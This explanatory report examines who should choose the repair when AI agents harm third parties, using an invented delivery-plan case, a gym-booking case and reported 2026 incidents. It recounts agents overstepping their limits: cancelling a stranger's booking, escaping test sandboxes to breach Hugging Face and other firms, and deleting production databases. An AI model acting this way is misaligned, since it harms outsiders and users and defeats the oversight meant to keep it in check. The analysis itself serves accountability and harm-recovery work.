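# Whose preferences govern repair when an agent harms third parties

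## The parties, the kinds of repair and the question of who decides

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as editing files, sending messages, making bookings or buying goods. Its user is the person or organisation that instructs it. Agents sometimes harm people other than their users, and somebody must then choose how to put things right. The user may want a quick and cheap fix. The harmed person may want the old situation restored, or money, or an admission of what happened. The companies that supply the agent have their own costs and reputations to consider. Repair means anything people do to put a harm right, whether or not the law requires it. A remedy is a repair that a court or other body can order.

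In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported a small case of this kind. A man named Andrew used an agent running on the OpenClaw software to book gym classes, and he was fourth on the waiting list for one of them. According to the account quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), Andrew asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, cancelled the place of the stranger who was first, and reported that Andrew was now third. The day after the news report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, published a note saying that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

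*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, describes a case with the same facts. It counts 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain any meaningful remedy. In 22 of these, a person took part in each step, and what needed correcting was mostly something the system had written, such as a false claim about somebody. In the other 20, the agent worked largely alone, and repair required undoing something it had done.

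### The parties

Agency law, the law on people who act for others, usually involves three parties: a principal who gives authority, an agent who uses it, and the third parties with whom the agent deals. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from this scheme, quoting the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law. An AI agent often adds two more parties, an operator and a vendor. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the agent, if that is not the user, such as a travel site whose booking agent takes instructions from customers. The vendor is the company that hosts the language model.

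*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that under this arrangement the victim sees the damage and the vendor holds the account records, but neither can connect the two alone. The victim may therefore have a good claim to choose the repair but not know whom to tell.

Repair requires a wide definition of a third party as anyone who is affected by the agent's action but did not instruct the agent, whether or not the agent dealt with them. A harmed party is a third party whose interests the action set back. Wang and colleagues describe two incidents that illustrate the boundary between users and third parties. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database of a founder who was using it. The founder suffered a loss, but was the user rather than a third party. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in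 mainland China for roughly 13 hours. The people who lost the service were third parties who had never had anything to do with the agent.

### The delivery plan

The following invented case involves most of these parties. A firm tells its agent to update a delivery plan that the firm shares with outside contractors. The agent deletes a freelance designer's drawings from the plan. It emails 40 customers a wrong delivery date and attaches everyone's contact details. It also orders 500 units from a supplier instead of 50. Three of the customers rely on the date and lose 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros.

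The firm is both the user and the operator, because it runs the agent itself. The designer and all 40 customers are harmed parties. Each customer's details went to the other 39, and three customers also lost a total of 6,000 euros. The supplier's position is less clear. The large order does it no harm, but a repair that cancels 450 units could, because the supplier may already have bought materials.

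### The kinds of repair

International law has established terms for kinds of repair, but they were devised for wrongs by states and apply only by analogy to a firm with a faulty agent. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that drafts rules of international law, lists restitution, compensation and satisfaction, which a state may owe singly or in combination. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), written for victims of gross human-rights violations, add rehabilitation (medical, psychological and social care) and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. Four plainer terms are enough for most harms that agents do.

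Restoration puts the thing or situation back as it was. The International Law Commission distinguishes two readings of this. The narrow reading re-establishes the situation that existed before the wrongful act, so the designer would get the deleted files back. The wide reading creates the situation that would exist now if the act had never happened, so it would also make up for the days the designer could not work from the files. The Commission chose the narrow reading, which leaves the lost days to compensation, because it avoids guessing what would have happened without the act.

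Compensation is money or another substitute for what was lost. It suits the three customers who lost money, but it suits the other 37 badly because nobody can make the recipients of an email forget what they read, and a disclosed telephone number has no obvious price.

These customers may care more about acknowledgement, which means admitting the harm, explaining it or apologising for it. The UN principles describe an apology that includes the facts and accepts responsibility, so "we regret any inconvenience" would not qualify.

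The remaining kind of repair is preventing a repeat. The firm could remove the agent's permission to delete files it did not create, or require it to get approval before writing to customers. This mostly benefits people who deal with the firm later, so a designer who never works for the firm again gains little from it.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, measured how often each kind of repair followed 1,060 AI incidents from a public repository. They classified the responses with a language model, after checking its answers against human coders. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents and structural changes that might prevent a repeat in 28%. Some form of remedy, which includes fines and dismissals, followed in 15%, and compensation in only 6%. The true share of compensation is probably higher, because the repository relies on public sources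 and misses quiet refunds and settlements. The 51% overstates acknowledgement, because denials also count as statements. For example, after a crash involving its driving system, Tesla released vehicle logs that pointed to driver error.

### Why the user's instructions do not settle the repair

The user's instructions do not settle which repair is right, because people can give permission only over their own affairs. The firm asked for an updated plan, and it can let the agent edit the firm's own pages to produce one. But the designer has agreed to nothing, and the firm cannot give up the designer's claim to the drawings or the customers' claim to privacy. The *Restatement* includes the same limit in its definition, under which a principal agrees that an agent may affect "the principal's legal relations".

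Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the party who grants an agent permission and the party who needs a remedy are often different people. In one of their examples, access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel somebody else's meeting. They reviewed 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of them. A way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review was clearly visible in only one, which was a general work on contestable AI, not a description of a working agent. A single coder classified a deliberately chosen sample, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish. Still, the documents treat outsiders as people who may suffer effects far more often than as people with standing to demand a repair or take part in deciding it.

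According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), value alignment, the effort to train the underlying models to behave in line with human values, has also paid little attention to third parties and has so far concentrated on the relationship between a model's provider and its user.

The firm and its vendor can agree by contract which of them will bear a loss, but the customers are not party to that contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that where no contract deals with harm to outsiders, they have at most the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how an agreement about costs would interact with those rules when several agents are involved.

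A US federal court has refused to accept a user's permission in place of another party's, though the dispute concerned access to accounts, not repair. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity AI's shopping agent, which had been logging into Amazon accounts at the account holders' request but without Amazon's permission. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

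Instructions are also weak evidence of what the user would want after something goes wrong. In the ABC report, Andrew asked whether he could move up the list. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. Neither version of the request covers what should happen to the person ahead of him, and when he learned that person had been removed, he asked the agent to undo it.

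### Choosing, paying and carrying out

Who chooses the repair, who pays for it and who carries it out are separate questions that are easy to confuse. It may well be right that a firm should pay for harm it caused, but that does not mean the firm should choose the repair, just as a guest who breaks a vase does not get to pick the replacement.

In the gym case, Andrew chose restoration, but his agent could not deliver it. The waiting list belonged to the gym, so only the gym could restore the stranger's place. If the gym had also offered that person a free class, it would have been paying for an action it neither requested nor carried out.

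Rules for repair can deliberately separate payment from fault. Under the UN General Assembly's principles for victims, a state may provide the reparation first and recover the cost from the liable party afterwards. Haykel (2025), in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, discusses no-fault schemes that compensate people harmed by AI agents and pay quickly because nobody has to establish who did wrong. A customer of the firm could receive 2,000 euros from such a scheme before anyone had decided who was to blame.

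The choice of repair cannot be wholly separated from who pays for it, though. Someone choosing a repair at another's expense has little reason to stop at a fair amount, while someone who must also pay has an incentive to choose less. The second problem currently looks more common. Xiao and colleagues found compensation in 65 incidents, and AI companies provided it in 53 of them. Company discretion or legal negotiation typically determined its form, with little involvement from the people harmed.

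### Four rules for choosing

The simplest rule is that the user decides. The best argument for it is that control should go with responsibility. The firm set the agent to work and will probably have to answer for the result. It also has access to the plan and the order system and can act within the hour, while asking everyone for their opinion could take weeks.

Letting the harmed party decide gives the choice to the person who never accepted the risk and who knows best what was lost. Without that power, the designer could lose the drawings and then have to accept whatever the firm thought they were worth. Law between states tends to give the injured party this choice. Under article 43 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the injured state may specify "what form reparation should take", and the International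 Law Commission explains that in most circumstances it may choose compensation instead of restitution. The choice is legally limited, for instance when restoration is impossible or its burden is out of all proportion to its benefit.

An impartial standard, such as a court's judgment or a published scale of payments, takes the decision away from both sides. Neither the firm nor the designer is a fair judge of their own dispute. Under a common standard, two customers with the same loss receive the same repair even if only one complains. A standard also works when nobody can reach the harmed person. Some researchers are trying to give agents such a standard. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human raters compare how well two agents mitigated a harm.

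The decision could also combine the wishes of everyone affected, since people who must live with a repair have some claim to a say in it. Cancelling the surplus order helps the firm but may hurt the supplier, and a single correction has to serve 40 customers with different needs. Combining everyone's wishes takes longer, though, and the designer would have to share the decision about a loss that nobody else suffered. There is also little practice to learn from, because only 29% of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied included an action that more than one group took part in.

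### The drawings under each rule

Suppose a backup holds the drawings from a week before the deletion, and the designer's five days of work since then exist nowhere else. The firm wants to put the old drawings back in the plan at once and consider the matter closed. The designer doesn't want them back, because they carry the designer's name and contain errors that the lost work had corrected. The designer would rather redo the five days of work for a fee and have the firm explain the deletion to everyone who uses the plan. The customers mainly want the drawings for the next deliveries to be correct.

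| Who or what decides | Repair of the drawings |
|---|---|
| The user | The firm puts the old drawings back and pays nothing. |
| The harmed party | The old drawings stay out. The firm pays the designer to redo the five days' work and tells everyone who uses the plan what happened. |
| An impartial standard: restore what is recoverable, then pay for the rest | The firm puts the old drawings back and pays the designer for five days at the going rate. |
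| The combined wishes of all affected | The firm puts the old drawings back, marked as out of date, and pays the designer to redraw only the sheets that the next deliveries need. |

The compromise in the bottom row is the customers' first choice, and both the firm and the designer could plausibly rank it second. A different method of combining their wishes might lead to another repair, so this rule is incomplete until someone specifies the method. The standard also needs to be specified, since one that ranked accuracy above speed would keep the old drawings out of the plan, as the designer wishes.

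The designer receives five days' pay whether the designer chooses the repair or the standard sets it. Under the standard, however, faulty drawings keep circulating under the designer's name, and the going rate for five days' work does not compensate for that. If the designer chooses, customers have to wait, because the plan has no drawings until the new ones are ready.

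## Stopping the harm and telling the people affected

A wrong delivery date can cost a customer money the same afternoon, but the firm, the designer and the customers could argue about the right repair for weeks. Before anyone settles who chooses the repair, the firm should therefore take these steps in this order: halt the agent, preserve the record of what it did, contain the damage in ways that leave later choices open, find out whom the agent affected, and tell them. The order matters most when the steps conflict, for instance when the quickest way to contain a leak is to delete the evidence of it.

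A case from July 2026 involved most of these steps. Agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment without permission and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published dated accounts of their response.

### Halting the agent

Halting an agent means stopping its current task and withdrawing its access to accounts and tools. For the firm, that involves one agent and a few passwords. OpenAI had many agents running and needed several rounds to stop them, according to its technical report. It stopped the active tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

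OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced this to the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the public internet. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Whoever runs an agent has a reason to wait, because they lose a day's work if they halt it needlessly, while much of the harm from halting it late falls on outsiders.

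An agent may stop on its own, but nobody should rely on that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models getting into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. One model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck. In a fourth incident, found later, a model entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Agents therefore need a way to abort a task, and users need a way to stop them from outside.

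### Keeping the record

OpenAI's agents had left files in a publicly readable account on an outside storage service. The company removed the files from public view and preserved them. On 20 July its staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files and contacted Hugging Face. Deleting the files would also have stopped the leak, but OpenAI might then have lost the clue to whom its agents had harmed.

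For the delivery plan, the record consists of the instruction, the agent's log, the plan before and after the change, the supplier's order, and the email with its attachment and recipients. The log alone is not enough because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, an agent's history may show that it sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. The firm has a conflict of interest because it holds evidence that customers could use against it. It could reduce that conflict by giving a sealed copy to someone both sides trust.

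Keeping everything can cause further harm, because the customers' details can leak from every extra copy of the attachment. Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting who may see each part of a record and how long an organisation keeps it, but keeping selected material longer once a dispute begins.

### When to act without asking

Containing harm often means interfering in other people's affairs before they can agree to it. Under a reasonable test, the firm may act first if waiting would make the harm worse and the firm can reverse the step if the person concerned later refuses it.

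| Step | Would delay worsen the harm? | Can the firm reverse it? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent from writing to customers | Yes, it may send more emails | Yes | Act now |
| Ask the supplier to pause the order | Yes, the supplier may buy materials | Yes, if the pause is short | Act now |
| Put the week-old drawings back | Not before the next delivery | No, once contractors have worked from them | Ask the designer |
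| Delete the email from customers' mailboxes | Yes, people may copy the contact details | No | Preserve copies and ask the customers |

A step counts as reversible only if the firm can undo the step's consequences. In Shi and DiFranzo's example, restoring a local file does not retract a published release. A pause can also become a cancellation if the supplier gives the production slot to another buyer, so the firm should set an end date when it asks for a pause.

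Deleting the email would take away a choice that belongs to the customers. The customer who lost 3,000 euros needs the email to prove that the firm gave the wrong date. Without it, any claim for compensation depends on the firm's own records. The same problem arises if an agent publishes a false accusation. Its user should take the text down quickly to limit its spread but save a copy, because the accused person needs the wording and the place of publication to ask for a correction that reaches the same readers.

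One objection to the test is that the firm itself decides what is urgent and may call any convenient step urgent. It should therefore write down its reasons and tell the people concerned what it did, so that they can ask it to reverse the step.

Some urgent steps cannot be undone, however carefully the firm prepares. Before taking such a step, the firm should use the fastest means available to ask the people who would lose by it. It should go ahead without an answer only if waiting would clearly harm those same people more than the step would.

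### What outsiders can learn about an agent's action

A notice helps people only if they can connect it to a particular action and to somebody who can correct that action. Shi and DiFranzo follow the connection through seven stages. For the firm's email, the stages lead to these questions:

1. **Permission:** Who allowed the agent to write to customers, and about what?
2. **Action:** Which email went out, and whose data did it contain?
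3. **Trace:** What evidence links the firm's instruction to the email?
4. **Checkpoint:** Where could somebody have stopped the email before it went out?
5. **Validation:** Who or what checked the date and the attachment, using evidence other than the agent's own account?
6. **Recovery:** What can the firm undo or make up for, and how soon?
7. **Contestation:** How can a customer challenge what happened and obtain a review?

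A gap at an early stage can make later stages useless. For example, a customer may have a right to complain, but the complaint may fail because nobody can find the record of the email.

In their audit of 63 public documents, Shi and DiFranzo found that 40 clearly described the tools through which an agent acts, 37 the records of its activity and 30 its effects on third parties. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 an independent check, 2 a means of recovery and 1 a way to contest an action.

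These low figures partly reflect a strict standard. Shi and DiFranzo did not count an agent retrying a task as recovery, and they counted a feedback form as a clear way to contest an action only if the document described a review. They found partial descriptions of recovery in another 38 documents and of contestation in another 28. So developers often mention rollback or feedback but rarely explain what an outsider could obtain from either.

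The audit relied on a single coder, and its sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, which should have made safeguards easier to find. But 46 of the 63 documents were research papers, whose writers had little reason to describe a complaints procedure. None of the other 17 clearly described recovery. Because the audit covers only public documents, it measures what an outsider can look up, not how often companies repair harm.

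Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving people outside the firm a short account of the action that involved them. It would include a reference number, the authority claimed for the action, the organisation responsible and a way to seek a correction. A customer would not need access to the agent's full log, which may contain other people's data.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

The firm's customers know whom to contact because the email came from the firm. The person who lost a place in the gym class could see that the booking was cancelled but had no way of knowing that an agent had cancelled it, or whose agent it was.

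Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the responsible account when an agent uses a language model hosted by a vendor. The victim reports the harm to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The marker could be an invented reference number in a reply to one of the agent's messages. The body then asks vendors to search their logs for the marker from around the time it was placed. A match points to a session and the account behind it. The vendor can then warn the owner, suspend the account, or pass the result on for investigation.

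A dishonest owner could filter out unusual strings before they reach the model. Against such an owner, the authorised body would instead use a combination of features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each feature is common, but few sessions contain the same combination within a short period. Removing the features would also deprive the agent of information it needs for its task.

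In tests on synthetic conversations, web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection of simple markers when the owner is not trying to hide. They also report that subtler markers survived deliberate attempts to remove them. The results are good evidence that log searches can work technically, but they don't establish whether vendors would agree to run them for victims.

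The method also requires the agent to read the marker, usually after somebody has noticed the harm. An agent that harasses someone every day will probably read it, but one that cancels a booking and never returns will not. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own machines.

A public register of agents might help in some of these cases. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026. It is meant to help people find out who is behind an agent, much as domain names and security certificates do for websites. It would not identify an owner who never registers. Lopez also describes a hypothetical agent that pays for its own server and no longer belongs to anyone.

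An outsider who cannot trace an agent can still protect what remains, save the evidence and ask the platform for help. The gym, for example, could restore the stranger's place without knowing whose agent had taken it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company secured its systems, replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company still did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its findings on 16 July and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

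The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had uncovered the address of an OpenAI system and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had identified.

Few victims could investigate an incident as Hugging Face did. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran another model on its own machines. A freelance designer has neither the logs nor the staff for such an investigation. This is a strong reason to place the duty to search and notify on whoever ran the agent.

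### The customers' email

Suppose the firm discovers the mistaken email an hour after the agent sent it. The firm would rather say nothing. Apart from wanting to avoid embarrassment, it can reasonably argue that many recipients may never open the attachment and that a warning would draw attention to it. The customers want to know that their details went out, and each wants the other 39 to delete those details. But some also need to keep the message as proof of the date the firm gave, or as proof that the firm disclosed their phone number if unwanted calls begin.

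Silence about the wrong date is hard to defend, because three customers are about to lose 6,000 euros by relying on it and a correction within the hour might prevent the whole loss. There is a stronger argument for silence about the leaked attachment, but only the customers can take some precautions, such as changing a number or being wary of callers who claim to represent the firm, and they cannot do so unless they know about the leak.

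The dispute over deletion is easier to settle if the firm treats the attachment and the text separately. It can ask recipients to delete the attachment and not to use or share the details, but tell them they may keep the text. It should store one sealed copy of the complete email with the list of recipients, so that any customer can later prove the disclosure. Some recipients may ignore the request, so the firm should not promise that the details are gone. Recalling the whole email would be worse, because it would remove the proof of the date without reaching copies people had already saved or forwarded.

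The firm should write to each customer separately to avoid repeating the leak. In the notice, it should give the correct date, explain which details went to whom, name a person who will answer questions, and ask what the customer needs. Offering 50 euros in return for dropping all claims would be premature, because customers cannot yet know how much the leak will harm them.

European data-protection law may require less than this. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, the firm must report the leak to the data-protection authority unless the leak is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Where feasible, it must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak. Article 34 requires the firm to tell the customers only if the leak is likely to put them at high risk.

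A list of office telephone numbers might fall below that level, while the private number of someone hiding from a stalker would probably exceed it. The firm may not know which of its customers is in that position, so it has good reason to tell all 40. The two articles deal only with breaches of personal data, so they don't cover the customers who relied on the wrong date.

### How AI companies gave notice in 2026

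OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own test records and published its first three incidents on 30 July. Meta admitted a similar incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, except the date Google learned of its incidents, which comes from the outside tester.

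| Company | When the agents entered outside systems | When the company knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September |
| Google | May | Late July | By 18 September |

OpenAI and Anthropic gave notice quickly once they knew whom their agents had harmed, and most of the delay came before that. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, so they had had no reason to check for damage. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at that point, and had notified all of them by September.

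Finding everyone affected took more than one search. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth incident, which it found in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The number of affected systems can also exceed the reported number of organisations. In one incident, a model's software ran on 15 outside systems, and Anthropic also notified the public registry that the software had spread through.

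Google's speed is harder to judge. Irregular, the company that ran the tests, said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying "We ensured the three entities were made aware", but the quote doesn't include a date. Meta told Fortune (2026) it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. A retrospective may help the public, but an affected company needs a direct message much sooner.

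Sometimes the user is better placed than the vendor to report an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions that a Claude model had taken on the internet during a test the institute was running.

Early accounts can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. In July it had also reported that one model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data; in September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

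Waiting for the final analysis would have left the affected organisations uninformed for another month or more. A first notice should therefore give the known facts, label any explanation as provisional and promise an update. The organisation that receives it may then have to warn its own users, because the AI company may not know who they are.

The companies mostly offered practical help as repair. OpenAI investigated the incident jointly with Hugging Face, contributed to Hugging Face's written review and admitted it to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of other services on which its agents had used exposed credentials. Anthropic worked to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached. Google and its testing partner changed their procedures, which mainly protects others in future. According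 to Xinhua, Google said its incidents had caused no damage.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned compensation in its July statement. For Hugging Face, access to models may well have been more useful than a modest payment, since commercial models had blocked its own investigation. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether Hugging Face asked for this access or accepted what OpenAI proposed.

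Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reports. Despite this and the two companies' cooperation, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

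## Undoing an action that others have already relied on

Reversing an agent's mistake can harm people who had no part in it. By the time somebody notices the mistake, other people may have relied on it, meaning that they did something they would otherwise have done differently or not at all. Reversal is still the obvious repair once the agent has stopped and the people affected know what it did. It is often easy on a computer, and it seems harmless because it only removes something that should never have happened.

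When Andrew's agent cancelled the first person's place on the waiting list for a gym class, the people below moved up. Suppose a place in the class then came free, and the person now at the top of the list accepted it and paid for a babysitter. If the gym gave that place to the stranger whom the agent had removed, it would correct one wrong by taking the place from someone who had only accepted an offer.

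### Undo in shared documents

Designers of group editors, programs that let several people change the same document, faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in shared virtual reality, distinguishes local undo, which reverses only a person's own changes, from global undo, which can reverse anyone's.

Suppose contractors and office staff make 12 edits to the delivery plan before anyone notices that the designer's drawings are gone. Global undo removes the latest edit first, whoever made it, so the firm would have to undo all 12 before reaching the deletion. Local undo, run from the agent's account, would skip the 12 edits and reverse the agent's last change, which here was the deletion.

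Most software uses local undo. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) suggests that this is because global undo is too demanding, since people would have to keep track of everyone else's changes while editing and agree on a single order in which the changes happened. Local undo also keeps people from reversing each other's work, but it does not protect anyone who has built on the action being undone. A contractor who sketched a replacement for the missing drawings may find the sketch redundant once the drawings are restored.

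Selective undo, which Prakash and Knister proposed, lets people undo one earlier change and keep the rest. According to *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for tracking versions of data, the result should be the same as if the chosen operation had never happened but all the later ones had.

The plan is A0 before the deletion, A1 just after it and A13 after the 12 later edits. The program first works out the inverse of the deletion, the change that turns A1 back into A0. It cannot apply this inverse directly, because everyone's copy is now at A13. Instead, it calculates the change to A13 that would have the same effect as removing the deletion from the history, and sends this change to all copies as a new edit.

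The calculation assumes that people would still have made the later edits, which is often false. In *Baseline*, undoing an entry also has no effect if somebody has since written to the same place. If a contractor put a sketch where the deleted drawings used to be, undoing the deletion would leave the sketch there and the drawings missing.

*A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) describes the first selective undo method, which swapped the chosen operation with each later one until it was last in the history, then ran its inverse. If two operations could not be swapped, the program aborted the undo. Some later methods can undo any operation. For repair, though, an abort can be useful because it alerts people that they have a choice to make. If a program always produces a result, that choice may be made without anyone noticing.

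Software also misses any dependence that the file doesn't record. Suppose a haulier checks the plan for the size of a crate, finds no drawing because it was deleted, and enters a larger van on another page. Nothing in the document links the van to the deletion, so only the haulier can explain why the van was changed.

### Compensating actions and agent rollback

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can keep other people waiting for the data it holds. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, and letting other people's transactions run in between. If the saga fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the saga has already done.

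A saga might book a trip that requires a flight and a hotel. The first step reserves the flight, and if the second step finds no hotel, a compensating action cancels the reservation. Cancelling does not restore everything, because another traveller may have found the flight full in the meantime and bought a train ticket. Sagas make other people wait less, but they also let those people rely on steps that the database may later reverse.

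*POLAR* (2026) cites the classical definition, under which an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the initial state. By this definition, anyone with a complete backup can reverse a deletion if the state is just the contents of the plan, but a backup isn't enough if the state also includes the haulier's van.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's own information and the changes it has made to the world. A program can always roll back the information by deleting the most recent part of the agent's context. It can roll back only some of the changes, because for some actions compensation doesn't exist or is too burdensome.

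Several recent systems apply these ideas to agents. *POLAR* describes two of them. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, keeps a stack of its actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each group of changes. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after the agent has acted. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts so that it can try something else.

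These systems are designed mainly to get a task running correctly again. A severity score might show that a service is back up without showing that a contractor had spent money because of the original error.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability. Reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, is even rarer than correcting a stored fact or compensating for a half-finished task. The survey attributes the gap partly to missing records. Unless an agent records which information led to which decisions and effects, nobody can later find everything that needs repair.

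Users can also prepare for irreversible actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. It leaves open how to undo one agent's work when several agents have been acting on the same data, because the reversal may have to be coordinated with the other agents.

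*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) presents rollback partly as a way to limit harm to third parties, and notes that banks already void fraudulent transactions. But it warns that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to undo mistakes. That risk is a good reason to charge users for the costs that a reversal imposes on others.

### The twelve later edits

The firm can deal with the 12 later edits to its delivery plan in four steps:

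1. List everything people did after the deletion, including relevant actions outside the plan.
2. Mark each action that its author would have done differently, or not at all, if the drawings had still been there.
3. Choose provisionally between a full rollback, a selective undo and a forward correction, which leaves later work in place and adds whatever is needed to put the plan right.
4. Before carrying out the choice, ask everyone whose work it would destroy or make useless.

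Seven of the edits have nothing to do with the drawings. One corrects a street number, for instance, and another adds a driver's new telephone number. The other five depend on the deletion:

| Later edit | Can software detect the dependence? | What the firm should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A fitter puts a rough sketch where the drawings were | Yes, both edits use the same place | Should the sketch stay? |
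| A carpenter adds measurements to the sketch | Yes, the measurements are attached to it | Do the measurements still hold? |
| An office worker renumbers the remaining sheets | Probably, both edits change the list of sheets | Has anyone used the new numbers? |
| A haulier switches to a larger van because the crate size is missing | No | What would it cost to switch back? |
| The fitter moves an installation from Tuesday to Friday to wait for drawings | No | Has the customer already agreed to Friday? |

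A full rollback would return the plan to its state before the deletion and remove all 12 edits. A driver might then go to the wrong street number because the firm had erased a correction unrelated to its mistake. Full rollback makes sense if nobody has done anything since the error, or if everyone who has would rather start again.

With selective undo, the firm could restore the drawings from the week-old backup and keep the seven independent edits. If the designer still refuses to have the faulty drawings back, the firm should choose a forward correction, which would keep all 12 edits, add a notice that the drawings are missing, and give a date for new ones.

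Suppose instead that the designer accepts the old drawings as a stopgap, provided the firm marks them as out of date. The fitter wants to keep the sketch because it shows a doorway missing from the drawings, and the carpenter confirms that the measurements are right. Nobody has used the new sheet numbers. The haulier can switch back to the smaller van for 80 euros, and the customer has already taken Friday off work. The firm should then put the sketch beside the drawings, restore the old numbers, pay the haulier the 80 euros and keep the installation on Friday.

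Nobody has lost work without agreeing to it, although this plan differs from both the one that existed before the deletion and the one that would exist if the agent had never made its mistake. The firm had to contact only a few people. If there were hundreds of dependent edits, it could not have long conversations with everyone who made them, and it would need a way to combine any conflicting answers.

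### When harm reaches a customer's customers

Later actions are harder to list when the user's customers have customers of their own. PocketOS supplies software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April. The command it sent to PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, took nine seconds and also deleted the backups stored with the database.

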